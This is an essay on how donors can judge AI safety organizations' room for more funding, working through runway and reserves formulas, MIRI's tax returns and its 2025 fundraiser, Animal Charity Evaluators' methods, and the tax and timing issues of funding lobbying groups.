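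In the interview, Karnofsky agreed that unsafe AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that this team's work would help. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as publications, patents or commercial products. The institute replied that releasing knowledge useful for building AI could be dangerous, an argument that health charities rarely have to make about their own results.

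Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and already a donor, discussed the institute with Karnofsky in May. He thought it had enough money for its current work but should consider how it would scale up the search for answers if it had more (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. On that view, a group with no plans for using more money should make such plans. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that the institute's concepts might not apply at all to the AI that eventually arrived, a disagreement that financial information could not have settled.

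The published interview annoyed some of the institute's supporters. One of its fundraisers complained that Karnofsky had spoken to someone who ran a student summer program and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs, and that no leader had seen the notes. Karnofsky replied with details the fundraiser had not known. He had asked the institute's president, Michael Vassar, whom to meet, and Vassar had arranged for him to meet Murray. Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had then both sent corrections.

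Karnofsky was right about the procedure, and the main answer was probably right too. Willey noted that the institute had received $631,794 in 2009 and more in 2010, but she did not dispute the statement that it had no immediate plans, and Tallinn had the same impression. Still, a program manager is an odd choice to answer questions about a budget, and the institute later said Murray's answers had not represented it well.

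By the end of 2011 the institute was trying to raise $100,000, about a fifth of its yearly spending. The first item on its list of plans was its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. A commenter objected that the Summit usually broke even or made a little money, so it would take place with or without another donation. Murray had told Karnofsky the same thing in February, so a donor who had kept the notes could have excluded the Summit when judging whether the institute needed more money.

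### Six years of reviews

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, reviewed AI safety organizations every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks read each organization's papers, compared its output with its budget, and compared its reserves with the next year's budget to judge how urgently it needed money.

Output divided by budget gives only an average, as Larks acknowledged, and a group may not maintain that average as it grows. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent about $140,000 in 2018 and produced a lot for that amount. It wanted $1.5 million over three years, partly to employ its three key staff full time. Larks thought this was a fairly safe way to expand, but warned that many small groups become less productive as they grow. In 2019, when the institute was supposed to expand, its output fell. Larks planned to donate anyway in case the timing was just unlucky. That was reasonable,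 because with so few researchers, a single delayed paper can make a year look unproductive.

Comparing a group's reserves with next year's budget also has a weakness, because it takes for granted the growth plan that the donor is trying to check. AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI might develop, had just over $400,000 at the end of 2018. That would last a little over a year at its planned budget of $360,000, but more than four years at the $90,000 it had just spent.

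The estimate of a group's reserves also depends on the formula. In 2018 Larks subtracted committed funding from the next year's budget before dividing the group's cash by it, but in later years did not subtract it. The invented AI safety group has $800,000 in the bank, $1.1 million of committed funding and a planned budget of $2.6 million. It has a little over six months of reserves under the 2018 formula and less than four under the later one.

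Larks focused on papers partly because they are easier to measure than outreach. Public interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, but it was hard to say who deserved the credit. Papers also stop being a useful measure when a group keeps them secret. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Larks saw good reasons for this, but also that a group with nothing to show could say the same. Large donors might solve this problem by reading the secret work and vouching for it. Larks had donated to MIRI for years but did not in 2019, mainly because of the secrecy.

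In 2022 Larks stopped doing the reviews, citing the time they took, a growing number of conflicts of interest, and the arrival of large donors. Larks argued that a small donor now had little to add. If a large funder already supports an organization, a small gift mostly replaces the funder's money. If large funders have rejected a big organization, a small donor who disagrees with them is quite likely wrong. If large funders have never heard of a small organization, Larks probably couldn't help donors find it either.

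This argument is strongest for big research groups that large funders already support, and weaker for other groups. Funders sometimes turn a group down for legal or reputational reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Larks had also argued in earlier reviews that new organizations should get their money from people who know them well, and such donors can still find something the large funders missed. The large funders also may not last. One of the two that Larks named was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year.

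### How Animal Charity Evaluators does it

The closest established model for advocacy groups comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help farmed and wild animals. Some of these charities campaign for new laws or company policies, and others do research, so their results are often as hard to measure as those of AI safety groups.

In 2022 the evaluator asked charities to project their revenue, spending and programs over the next 30 months, and rated its confidence in each planned expansion. It gave a high rating to plans that were in line with past growth and held back mainly by lack of money. A plan that depended on finding a director to build a team in a new country might get a medium rating. The evaluator also asked what each charity would do with an unexpected $200,000, roughly what a recommendation brought in each year. For top-tier charities, the sum was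 $1 million. Because it named a sum, this question was less vague than GiveWell's first application form.

Finally, the evaluator compared each charity's actual reserves with its target and could count a shortfall as room for more funding. In its example, the evaluator has high confidence that a charity could absorb $200,000 and medium confidence that it could absorb $1 million, and the charity is $100,000 short of its reserves target. The evaluator estimates the charity's room for more funding at $700,000 for the first year but doesn't give a formula. One way to reach that total is to count the first $200,000 in full, the remaining $800,000 at half, and the reserves shortfall in full. This approach resembles GiveWell's levels but uses confidence ratings instead of probabilities.

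The method had changed by 2025, as Animal Charity Evaluators' *Evaluation Criteria* explains. Charities now describe what they would do if their revenue rose, fell or stayed about the same. The evaluator rates the likely effectiveness of each growth plan on a seven-step scale and excludes those below "moderate/high." It would fund plans at that level, though perhaps not fully. A charity's room for more funding is the total cost of its remaining plans. A charity must be able to use at least $200,000 a year, and the evaluator rechecks its recommended charities twice a year.

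Suppose the invented group received $2 million this year and wants $600,000 for researchers and computing power, $250,000 for a newsletter and $400,000 for a European office. If only the first plan is good enough, Animal Charity Evaluators' calculation puts the group's room for more funding at $600,000 rather than the $1.25 million it asked for. The equation in the first section gives $400,000, because it also includes the money in the bank and next year's lower income. Animal Charity Evaluators' calculation is simpler because it in effect assumes that this year's revenue will continue, but it can be badly wrong if a large grant is about to end.

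The 2025 method also leaves reserves out of the total, because building them up is a one-time cost. The estimate for the charity in the 2022 example would therefore fall by $100,000 even if nothing about the charity had changed. Animal Charity Evaluators calls its estimates speculative. A charity that loses a major funder will have more room than estimated, and one that fails to make an important hire will have less.

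Animal Charity Evaluators requires a minimum revenue as a rough sign that a charity can absorb more money (*Announcing the animal charities under evaluation in 2025*, 2025). This requirement would suit AI safety badly, because a brand-new organization would fail it, and Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to one, Resolution. The rest of the method can at least accommodate research. Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, has held a recommendation since 2015 and says the recommendation has helped bring in funding, though Faunalytics' *The Quiet Power Of Research* is mostly about how hard such work is to evaluate.

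### What transfers and what does not

Questions about cash, plans and funding scenarios work for almost any organization. The donor can ask the invented group which activities it would add or drop next year with $1.5 million, $2 million or $2.6 million. A year later she can check whether it hired the two researchers it promised. If it didn't, she has learned something about its absorptive capacity, whatever she thinks of its research.

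The later check can show that the group spent the money as planned, but a group can hire the people it promised to hire and still produce nothing useful.

When donors apply the method to research and advocacy groups, the most important thing they lose is a cost per unit of output. GiveWell can compare every program with cash transfers and set a cut-off. Animal Charity Evaluators struggles to do this for animal charities. When its uncertainty is too great, it uses measures such as the number of research papers published, and it admits that it has no obvious benchmark for interpreting them. An AI safety donor has the same problem with nearly every group. She can still compare a group's next project with the best project she knows of elsewhere, but this takes judgment, and two well-informed people may reach very different estimates of the same group's room for more funding.

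A research group also has no list of sites ready for funding. In 2015 AMF could name five possible net distributions and add up their cost. Each would have done much the same thing for different people, whereas a second research team may work on a different problem under a much less talented leader. The nearest equivalents to AMF's sites are candidates who would accept a job offer, experiments with a quoted computing cost, and good projects the group has stopped for lack of money. A group that can name these has a better case for funding than one that says it would "expand the research team."

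Research contracts can also make the gap larger than one year's spending. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford could hire someone only if it already had the money for the whole contract, usually four or five years. A researcher who costs $100,000 a year would add $100,000 to next year's spending but require $400,000 to $500,000 in advance. A donor who calculated the gap over one year would therefore overestimate, by a factor of four or five, how many people the institute could hire with a given sum.

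Donors to research and advocacy groups also lack quick feedback on their judgments. GiveWell learned within months that it had been too pessimistic about AMF's ability to make deals. Tallinn conceded in 2011 that nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed the institute's tools, which made their exact value hard to assess. If a donor overestimates how much a research group can usefully do, she may not find out for years.

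| | Health charity | Research group | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What more money buys | More of the same program | Researchers and computing power | Lobbyists, campaigns and advertising |
| Good evidence of a gap | Agreements waiting for funds | Candidates ready to accept, experiments with a known cost | A campaign with a date and a budget |
| Measure of results | Cost per life saved, or a multiple of cash transfers | Expert opinion of the work | A guess at how much the odds of a law changed |
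| When results become clear | Months to a few years | Often many years | The vote itself is clear, but a group's effect on it may never be |

### Why advocacy needs different questions

Advocacy groups have deadlines that they don't control. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an EA Forum post from 2026, gives the example of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern." The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of a defense bill, but the final version left it out after Nvidia lobbied against it. Extra money to defend the act could have helped while the final version was being negotiated, but after that it could only have helped with the next attempt. A delay does much less harm to a health charity's work, because a bed net that arrives six months late still protects someone.

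A yearly funding gap can be misleading for an advocacy group. If the main bill it works on comes to a vote in March, the donor should ask how much the group can usefully spend by then and how soon it could hire the people it needs. The group may also need to keep experienced staff through quiet months, because training a new lobbyist after a bill appears would take too long.

A campaign can also need a minimum amount of money to be worth running. Suppose an advertising campaign costs $600,000 and is useless at half the size. If other donors' gifts are equally likely to total any amount between $400,000 and $600,000, a $50,000 gift has a 25% chance of being what makes the campaign possible. That is good value, because the donor pays only a twelfth of the cost. But if the others have already raised $600,000, her gift adds nothing to the campaign, and if they have raised $100,000, it almost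 certainly won't be enough. She needs to know what the others have pledged, and what the group will do with her money if the campaign falls short.

The hardest problem is that nobody can assign a result to one group. If five groups each spend $500,000 supporting a bill that passes, each may report that it helped win a law for $500,000, though together they spent $2.5 million. Animal Charity Evaluators prevents this kind of double counting by reducing its estimates when other organizations contributed to an outcome. But a donor needs to know how much her gift changes the chance of success, and dividing the credit equally doesn't show that. Each group gets a fifth of the credit whether the bill needed all five groups or would have passed with four, in which case the fifth group added nothing.

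A donor can narrow this down by asking what a group does that no other group would do if it didn't exist. Perhaps it has the only staff member a committee trusts, or it organizes voters in districts the others ignore. Legislative aides can sometimes confirm this. Even so, the answer will be a rough guess, and donors should be suspicious of an advocacy group that offers a precise cost per law.

### Do lobbying groups have more room than research groups?

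*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that individual donors should switch from research charities to lobbying groups. Under American tax law, donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3) organization, but it can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible.

According to the post, FAR.AI secured more than $30 million for research, and MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, received nearly $40 million. In 2025, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. Coefficient Giving made 158 grants from its AI fund that year. By the post's count, three were for policy work, and none of those went to a group that could lobby heavily.

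These figures show that safety lobbying was small, but not that it had room for more funding. The $310,000 is one group's lobbying expenditure, and it doesn't show the group's bank balance or what it would do with more money. Similarly, FAR.AI's $30 million doesn't prove that FAR.AI has run out of good uses for money. To compare the two kinds of group, a donor would need each one's plans and expected income, which the post doesn't include.

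*AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025) also recommends some lobbying groups that may not need small gifts or accept them. One started with $20 million from Anthropic. Another, ControlAI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most donors couldn't help it even if it had a large gap. In an October 2025 reply to the post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI politics, said he believed the AI Policy Network had funding for most of 2026, but he still felt good about giving it more. That is plausible, but the gift would pay for growth or later work rather than keep the group from running out of money soon.

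One reader of the 2026 post listed five more large policy grants that Coefficient Giving had made in 2025, and the author admitted that searching the database for the word "policy" had not been a robust method. All five grants went to 501(c)(3) organizations, so they did not contradict the narrower claim about lobbying groups. Another reader argued that whether a group did research or advocacy mattered more than its tax status. He thought advocacy charities such as Palisade and PauseAI were also short of money, because most big funders disliked advocacy about extinction risk. The author agreed but still thought the shortage was worst among 501(c)(4)s. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, closed after running out of money, which fits the broader claim that advocacy groups in general are underfunded.

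The post's best argument is about expected income. Private foundations, most donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for later giving to charity) and company matching schemes generally can't give much to 501(c)(4)s, and Coefficient Giving is cautious about political work. An individual's gift to a lobbying group is therefore less likely to lead a large funder to give less. The groups also may not simply be short of staff. A reader in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience wrote of searching for months and finding almost no AI safety jobs to apply for. One person's job search is weak evidence, but if money is scarce and qualified people are available, more money should help.

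An individual's gift is probably more likely to increase the budget of a lobbying group than that of a large research group with several major funders. The case against giving to research is weaker for small or new groups that those funders don't support. This comparison could soon be out of date, since the reader who defended the advocacy charities wasn't sure they would still be short of money in a year.

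The lobbying group must also make up for the lost tax deduction. The post works through the case of a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity. Under the rules that began in 2026, she can't deduct the first 0.5% of her income that she gives away, which is $25,000, and she saves 35% of the rest in federal tax:

$1,000,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

She could give $658,750 to a lobbying group at the same personal cost, so each dollar to the lobbying group has to do about 1.5 times as much good to match a dollar to the charity. State taxes can raise that ratio, and the calculation is different for donated shares, which many Anthropic employees are likely to give. If someone earns $3 million and gives only $15,000, none of the gift is deductible, so a dollar to either group costs the same.

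## How much money does the organization already have?

A donor who has found a promising group, whether it does research or lobbies, still needs to know how long it could keep working without her gift. She can calculate this runway from three figures:

runway in months = (unrestricted liquid funds + firm pledges due in the period) ÷ planned monthly spending

Liquid funds are cash and any investments the organization could sell quickly. A pledge is firm once the funder has committed to it in writing and the organization has met any conditions.

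The invented AI safety group has $800,000 in the bank and $1.1 million in firm pledges due next year. It plans to spend $2.6 million that year, or about $217,000 a month. Its cash alone would last 3.7 months, and the pledges extend this to 8.8 months. But if the pledged money doesn't arrive until June, the group will run out of cash in late April. The formula doesn't account for when the money arrives, so the donor should also ask when each pledge is due.

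Suppose $300,000 of the group's $800,000 is a restricted grant for a conference that is already in the budget. The grant can't pay researchers, but it covers the conference in full, so the donor should subtract $300,000 from both the cash and the planned spending. That leaves $500,000 to cover $2.3 million of spending, or 2.6 months, not counting the pledges.

### Where to find the figures

American nonprofits with at least $200,000 in yearly revenue or $500,000 in assets must generally file the full Form 990, a public tax return. According to the rating service Charity Navigator, smaller groups can file a shorter version, and those with less than $50,000 a year need only send a brief electronic notice. The newsroom ProPublica posts the longer returns online.

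A tax return gives the organization's revenue, expenses and net assets, which are what it owns minus what it owes. Net assets are often larger than reserves because they can include restricted money, an office building, or a grant that a funder has promised but not yet paid. Audited accounts separate these more clearly. In its *BBB Standards for Charity Accountability*, the BBB Wise Giving Alliance expects an audit from any charity with an income above $1 million, but notes that an audit may combine the finances of closely affiliated organizations. A donor to a research charity's lobbying arm should therefore also check the arm's separate tax return.

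British charities' accounts should make this easier to work out. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's guidance, *Charity reserves*, counts only unrestricted money as reserves, and leaves out buildings the charity uses and money it has set aside for essential future spending. Scotland's regulator, OSCR, gives nearly the same definition in *What are reserves?* (2025). In England and Wales, every charity must state in its annual report how much it holds in reserve and why.

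Many charities get their reserves figure wrong. The Charity Commission's *Charity reserves policies* (2018) reviewed the accounts of 106 charities with incomes over £500,000. A third gave no figure in their annual report, and only 22% gave the correct one. The most common mistake was counting buildings or money set aside for other uses, which makes a charity look richer than it is.

### Why one year's return can mislead

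MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, is an example of how little donors can learn from a single year's accounts. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The last column shows MIRI's net assets divided by its spending in the following year. The 2025 spending figure is MIRI's own estimate of $7.1 million.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year's end | Months of next year's spending |
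|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.8M | $6.1M | $8.6M | 13 |
| 2020 | $7.8M | $7.7M | $9.6M | 17 |
| 2021 | $25.6M | $6.8M | $29.6M | 67 |
| 2022 | $1.9M | $5.3M | $23.8M | 41 |
| 2023 | $1.9M | $6.9M | $19.7M | 36 |
| 2024 | $1.5M | $6.5M | $15.2M | 26 |

Two gifts of cryptocurrency account for most of MIRI's 2021 revenue, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous donor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, and Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave $4.4 million. Under the terms of the anonymous gift, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

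MIRI's income was nearly four times its spending in 2021, but it then ran deficits of between $3.4 million and $5 million a year, so any single year's return could mislead a donor. From 2021 to 2024, MIRI took in $30.9 million and spent $25.5 million, so the later deficits were not a sign of trouble. The gift's schedule didn't shorten MIRI's runway, since each part became available before MIRI needed it. The schedule did rule out a sudden expansion, because MIRI couldn't yet spend $13.1 million of the gift at the end of 2021.

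Ordinary grants can have the same effect. When a donor unconditionally promises an American charity several years of funding, the charity generally has to record all of it as revenue in the year it receives the promise. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced $2.65 million for MIRI over two years, an amount equal to more than half of MIRI's 2019 revenue. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. These totals alone don't show whether the $5.4 million surplus is spare money or is needed for the next year's salaries.

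Reserves can also shrink because investments lose value. In 2022 MIRI's expenses exceeded its revenue by $3.42 million, but its net assets fell by $5.85 million. The other $2.43 million, equal to more than five months' spending, was probably investment losses, since MIRI later said it kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds.

Finally, returns are old by the time donors see them. MIRI filed its return for 2018 in November 2019, according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The newest return on ProPublica's page covers 2024, so a donor who relies on it this December won't see what MIRI has received and spent in almost two years. She should ask MIRI for its current balance.

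### How MIRI arrived at $6 million

In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had moved from technical research to warning the public and governments about the dangers of AI much smarter than humans, and wanted to hire more people. MIRI published the calculation behind its fundraising target, which few groups do (MIRI, 2025).

MIRI expected to have $10 million in reserves at the end of the year if it raised nothing more. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million:

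$10 million ÷ $8 million × 12 = 15 months of runway

It wanted two years:

2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

The organization asked for $6 million. It hoped to get $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match the first $1.6 million of donations. The matching grant was conditional until donors had given $1.6 million, so until then it would not have counted as a firm pledge in the runway formula.

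MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million to allow faster hiring and more experiments. Reaching it would have brought its reserves to $20 million, enough for two years at $10 million a year, about the top of its 2026 budget range.

The $8 million budget is the least reliable number in the calculation, because MIRI's spending forecasts have tended to be low. MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, not counting the cost of moving to new offices, but its tax return shows it spent $6.1 million. For 2020 it forecast $6.8 million and spent $7.7 million. For 2024 it forecast $5.6 million and its return shows $6.5 million, though it made that forecast when the year was nearly over, so differences in accounting may explain some of the gap. If MIRI spent 15% more than planned in 2026, its original $10 million would last 13 months instead of 15.

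Donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, which raised $3.4 million with the full match, or 57% of its target. This brought MIRI's reserves to about $13.4 million and its runway to 20 months. Early in 2026, MIRI received another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

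Together with the original $10 million, these gifts total $26.3 million, or 39 months of spending from January 2026. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled, which rounds up from 2.6 times.

If MIRI spends $8 million in 2026 and receives nothing else, it will end the year with about $18.3 million. That covers two years at about $9.2 million a year, so by MIRI's own two-year standard it would have a gap only if it planned to spend more than that. With a 2027 budget of $12 million, for example, the target would be $24 million and the gap $5.7 million. A donor considering MIRI this December should therefore first ask about its 2027 budget.

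### A gap in reserves is not a gap in spending

MIRI could have paid for its whole $8 million budget for 2026 without raising anything and still had $2 million left. The $6 million was a gap in reserves, meaning the difference between what MIRI held and what it thought it should hold. Even with no other income, MIRI would not have needed to spend new donations until April 2027.

The dollar could still have made a difference sooner. MIRI said it was unsure whether to hire one or two new communications staff or many more, partly because of its funding. People who take a job in 2026 hope it will still be funded in 2028, so a longer runway can change whom a group hires now, even before it spends the extra money. A donor can test this by asking which positions the group would fill with 24 months of runway but leave empty with 15. If the group can't name any, the gift will probably have no effect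 for more than a year.

A gap in reserves also grows faster than the budget. If a group aims to hold two years of spending in reserve, every extra $1 million in its yearly budget adds $2 million to its target. If MIRI had planned to keep spending $7.1 million a year, its target would have been $14.2 million and its gap $4.2 million. Its planned $0.9 million budget increase therefore added $1.8 million to its request.

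Some appeals combine the two kinds of gap. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI, sought $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep 12 months of reserves. It hoped to hire one to three empirical researchers, another researcher and a community coordinator. A donor would need to know how much of the $400,000 was for the new hires, whose salaries recur every year, and how much was a one-time addition to reserves.

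### How much should an organization hold?

MIRI has changed its target for reserves. In its previous fundraiser, MIRI (2019) wrote that reserves of 1.25 to 1.5 years were "exactly where we want to be." It sought $1 million and raised $601,120, which left it with reserves of 1.2 to 1.4 years. It could still pursue most of its plans for growth, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). On a budget of $8 million, meeting the 2019 target in 2025 would have required $10 million to $12 million, so MIRI's gap would have been at most $2 million.

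A longer target is reasonable for a group that is less sure of its income and so needs larger reserves. By 2024 MIRI no longer knew how many of the donors to its technical research would also fund communications and policy work. But the choice of target accounts for at least $4 million of the $6 million request.

GiveWell (2011) has a rule for its own operating money that takes expected income into account. At every point in the next 12 months, GiveWell wants to have enough unrestricted money left for another 12 months. Suppose it spends $30,000 a month. With no expected income, it would need $720,000 now, or two years' spending. If it expected $500,000 six months from now, it would need $510,000, which would leave $360,000 just before the money came. If it simply subtracted the expected $500,000 from $720,000 and started with $220,000, it would have only $70,000 left at that point.

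GiveWell caps its reserves and grants away anything above the cap. It also limits any one donor to 20% of its operating costs and passes on the rest. According to GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?*, the two policies moved more than $140 million to health programs between 2018 and 2023, over twice what GiveWell spent on its own operations. Few donors need to ask whether GiveWell's reserves are too large, because any surplus goes to the programs it recommends. An AI safety group could adopt a similar rule, but it would have to name the groups that would get its surplus.

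If MIRI had used GiveWell's rule in 2025 and counted on matching its 2024 revenue of $1.5 million, with the income spread evenly over the year, it would have needed $14.5 million. Its gap would have been $4.5 million.

Funders often accept much less. The Skoll Foundation's *Decoding the Numbers* (2018), a guide to judging the finances of possible grantees, says that six months of cash is ideal but rare, and that more than three months is sufficient. The table applies each standard to a group in MIRI's position, with $10 million in reserves and an $8 million budget.

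| Standard | Months of spending | Reserves needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skoll Foundation, sufficient | 3 | $2M | none |
| Skoll Foundation, ideal | 6 | $4M | none |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 12 | $8M | none |
| MIRI in 2019 | 15 to 18 | $10M to $12M | $0 to $2M |
| GiveWell, with $1.5M of expected income | about 22 | $14.5M | $4.5M |
| MIRI in 2025 | 24 | $16M | $6M |

Charity watchdogs set upper limits on reserves instead of targets. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance wants a charity's available unrestricted net assets to be no more than three times its yearly spending, unless the charity prominently tells donors how much it has. CharityWatch's *High Assets Charities* also sets the limit at three years and lowers the grade of charities above it. In Canada, Charity Intelligence's *Rating Methodology* gives full marks for "need for funding" to charities whose reserves cover less than three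 years of program costs, and no marks to those whose reserves cover more than five.

These limits are too loose to help donors much in judging most AI safety groups, and they differ in which money is included. At the end of 2021, MIRI's net assets were 4.4 times its yearly spending, or about 2.4 times without the part of the anonymous gift that it couldn't yet use. MIRI would have passed the BBB test, which excludes restricted money, but Charity Intelligence, which includes most of that money, would have marked MIRI down.

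The Charity Commission does not set one level of reserves for all charities. It wants trustees to base their reserves on how reliable each source of income is, what they plan to spend, and the likely harm if money runs short. It also notes that reserves can look too high because a charity is having trouble spending its money. A donor who sees a large balance should consider this possibility, since trouble spending was the reason the Against Malaria Foundation had millions unspent in 2013.

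### Are long reserves worth having?

Large reserves are most justified when a group depends on a few funders. Suppose the invented group gets half its income from a foundation that makes grants once a year. If it had four months of cash, a single rejection would probably force it to lay people off before it could apply again. With 14 months, it could revise its application or look for other funders, and it could more easily turn down a grant whose conditions would distort its work.

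Reserves also let an organization change its strategy. MIRI began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and moved toward communications and governance in 2023. From 2022 to 2024 it took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million. A group with three months of cash would have had to convince new funders first. Reserves give the same freedom to a group that is making a mistake, so whether the change was good for the world depends on whether MIRI's new strategy is better than its old one.

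Research on nonprofits in general gives modest support for holding reserves. In *Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?*, Calabrese (2018) followed American nonprofits from 1995 to 2011 and found that reserves slightly reduced the shortfall in spending during downturns. Holding up to six months of spending, as is usually advised, was not enough to keep all spending on trend, though it might give nonprofits time to find other solutions. Calabrese found no sign that managers used spare money to enrich themselves, as economists have worried they would.

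How much a group needs in reserve depends on how much its income varies. Irvin and Furneaux (2021), in *Surviving the Black Swan Event*, calculated separate reserve targets for 25 kinds of nonprofit and warned that the common three-month rule may be far too low for some. Three months is too little for a group like MIRI, whose revenue fell from $25.6 million to $1.9 million in a single year. MIRI has also said that its fundraising results depend heavily on one to four large donors each year.

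One argument against long reserves is that other groups could use the money sooner. This matters more in AI safety, because money still in the bank when very powerful AI arrives may come too late to help. MIRI itself wrote that the next few years might be especially important. If a donor thinks there is a 10% chance each year that unspent money will become useless for this reason, a dollar held for 18 months loses about 15% of its expected value. That loss is worth accepting if the reserve lets the group hire someone it otherwise couldn't, but not if the reserve makes no difference to what the group does.

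Investment returns can offset some of what an organization loses by holding money instead of spending it. In 2024 MIRI received about $890,000 from investment income and asset sales, more than the $596,000 it received in donations. But a crash in technology stocks would reduce the wealth of many AI safety donors, and an organization that held similar shares would have smaller reserves just when it needed them.

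Large reserves may also put donors off. Calabrese (2011), in *Do Donors Penalize Nonprofit Organizations with Accumulated Wealth?*, found that charities received less in later years when their wealth seemed excessive, and advised them to build modest reserves. Donations to MIRI fell from $1.6 million in 2022 to $0.6 million in 2024, which fits this finding, but MIRI ran no fundraisers in those years and told donors in 2024 that it had no urgent need. One of its staff said it was reasonable to wait until MIRI asked. Donors may therefore have been responding sensibly to what MIRI told them rather than penalizing it for its wealth.

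For most AI safety groups, 12 to 18 months of runway seems a defensible target. That is enough to survive a failed grant application and give new staff some security, without leaving much money unused for years. A group that wants more should be able to explain which risk the extra months protect it from.

A donor who isn't convinced can keep her money and promise in writing to give it if the group's runway falls below, say, nine months. The group can then hire with more confidence. If other funders fill the gap first, as they did for MIRI, she can give the money to someone else.

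## Why do gaps persist when large funders have money to give?

A group can have a short runway and a sensible plan, and a donor may still wonder why Coefficient Giving, with about $1 billion to give this year, has not already funded the plan. Coefficient Giving may have rejected it or may not have looked at it.

### Five groups and $50 million

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He asked why they weren't fully funded if the money was available.

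Alexander said he had not thought the list through, so the $50 million is not an estimate of anyone's gap. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. The question is therefore why a funder that likes a group gives it less than it could use. Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but he gave four general reasons and said some gaps may already have closed.

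### Why a funder stops short

Some groups want money from donors other than the large funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. Policy groups also benefit from donors who suit their politics, so a conservative group needs conservative donors and a European group needs European ones.

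This kind of gap is real, and a gift can close it by more than the amount given. Suppose the invented AI safety group needs $2.6 million in new income and accepts no more than half of its income from any one funder. If it has raised $1 million elsewhere, it can take only $1 million from its main foundation, which leaves it $600,000 short. A gift of $300,000 would close the whole gap, because the group could then accept another $300,000 from the foundation. That works only if the foundation is willing, so the donor should ask what the group's limit is and whether the foundation has said it would give more.

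In other cases the extra work would be useful, but less useful than the funder's other options. Whether this gap is real depends on the donor's cut-off for what is worth funding. If she has nothing better to fund, or thinks the funder undervalues the work, she can reasonably pay for it. She should ask which parts of the budget the funder declined, and why, because a funder that paid for the researchers but not the newsletter may have thought the newsletter was less useful.

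The need may also have arisen after the last grant. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving can't investigate every grantee's new claims every few months. Suppose a foundation made a grant in February, and in August three researchers who had lost their jobs elsewhere asked to join the group. The gap is real if the group can use them well. The foundation hasn't seen the plan to hire them, so the lack of funding is no evidence against it. A donor can ask for the budget submitted with the February application. If it already included the three positions, the foundation probably considered them and decided not to fund them.

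A group may be short of money only because a large funder has not yet reviewed its renewal application. The gap could close as soon as the funder approves the renewal. A donor can ask when the group applied, when it expects an answer, and in which month it would run out of cash.

Finally, the gap may not exist. Muehlhauser suggested that Alexander might have heard that a group could use more money just after Coefficient Giving approved a huge grant to it. Donors can't rely on public records to find such grants. Manifund found that, as of November, Coefficient Giving's grants database still lacked its $160 million grant to Resolution and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, though Coefficient Giving had announced both. A donor should ask whether any funder has promised the group money that isn't yet public. If the group can't discuss the grant, it can still say whether its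 stated gap accounts for everything funders have told it.

Larks, who used to review AI safety groups, replied that Coefficient Giving should tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant. A donor could ask Coefficient Giving the same question about a group, with that group's permission, but if its staff are too busy to review renewals, they may not have time to answer.

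### How scarce are grantmakers?

Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate. While working at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw it reject plausibly good enough proposals, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because it had too few staff.

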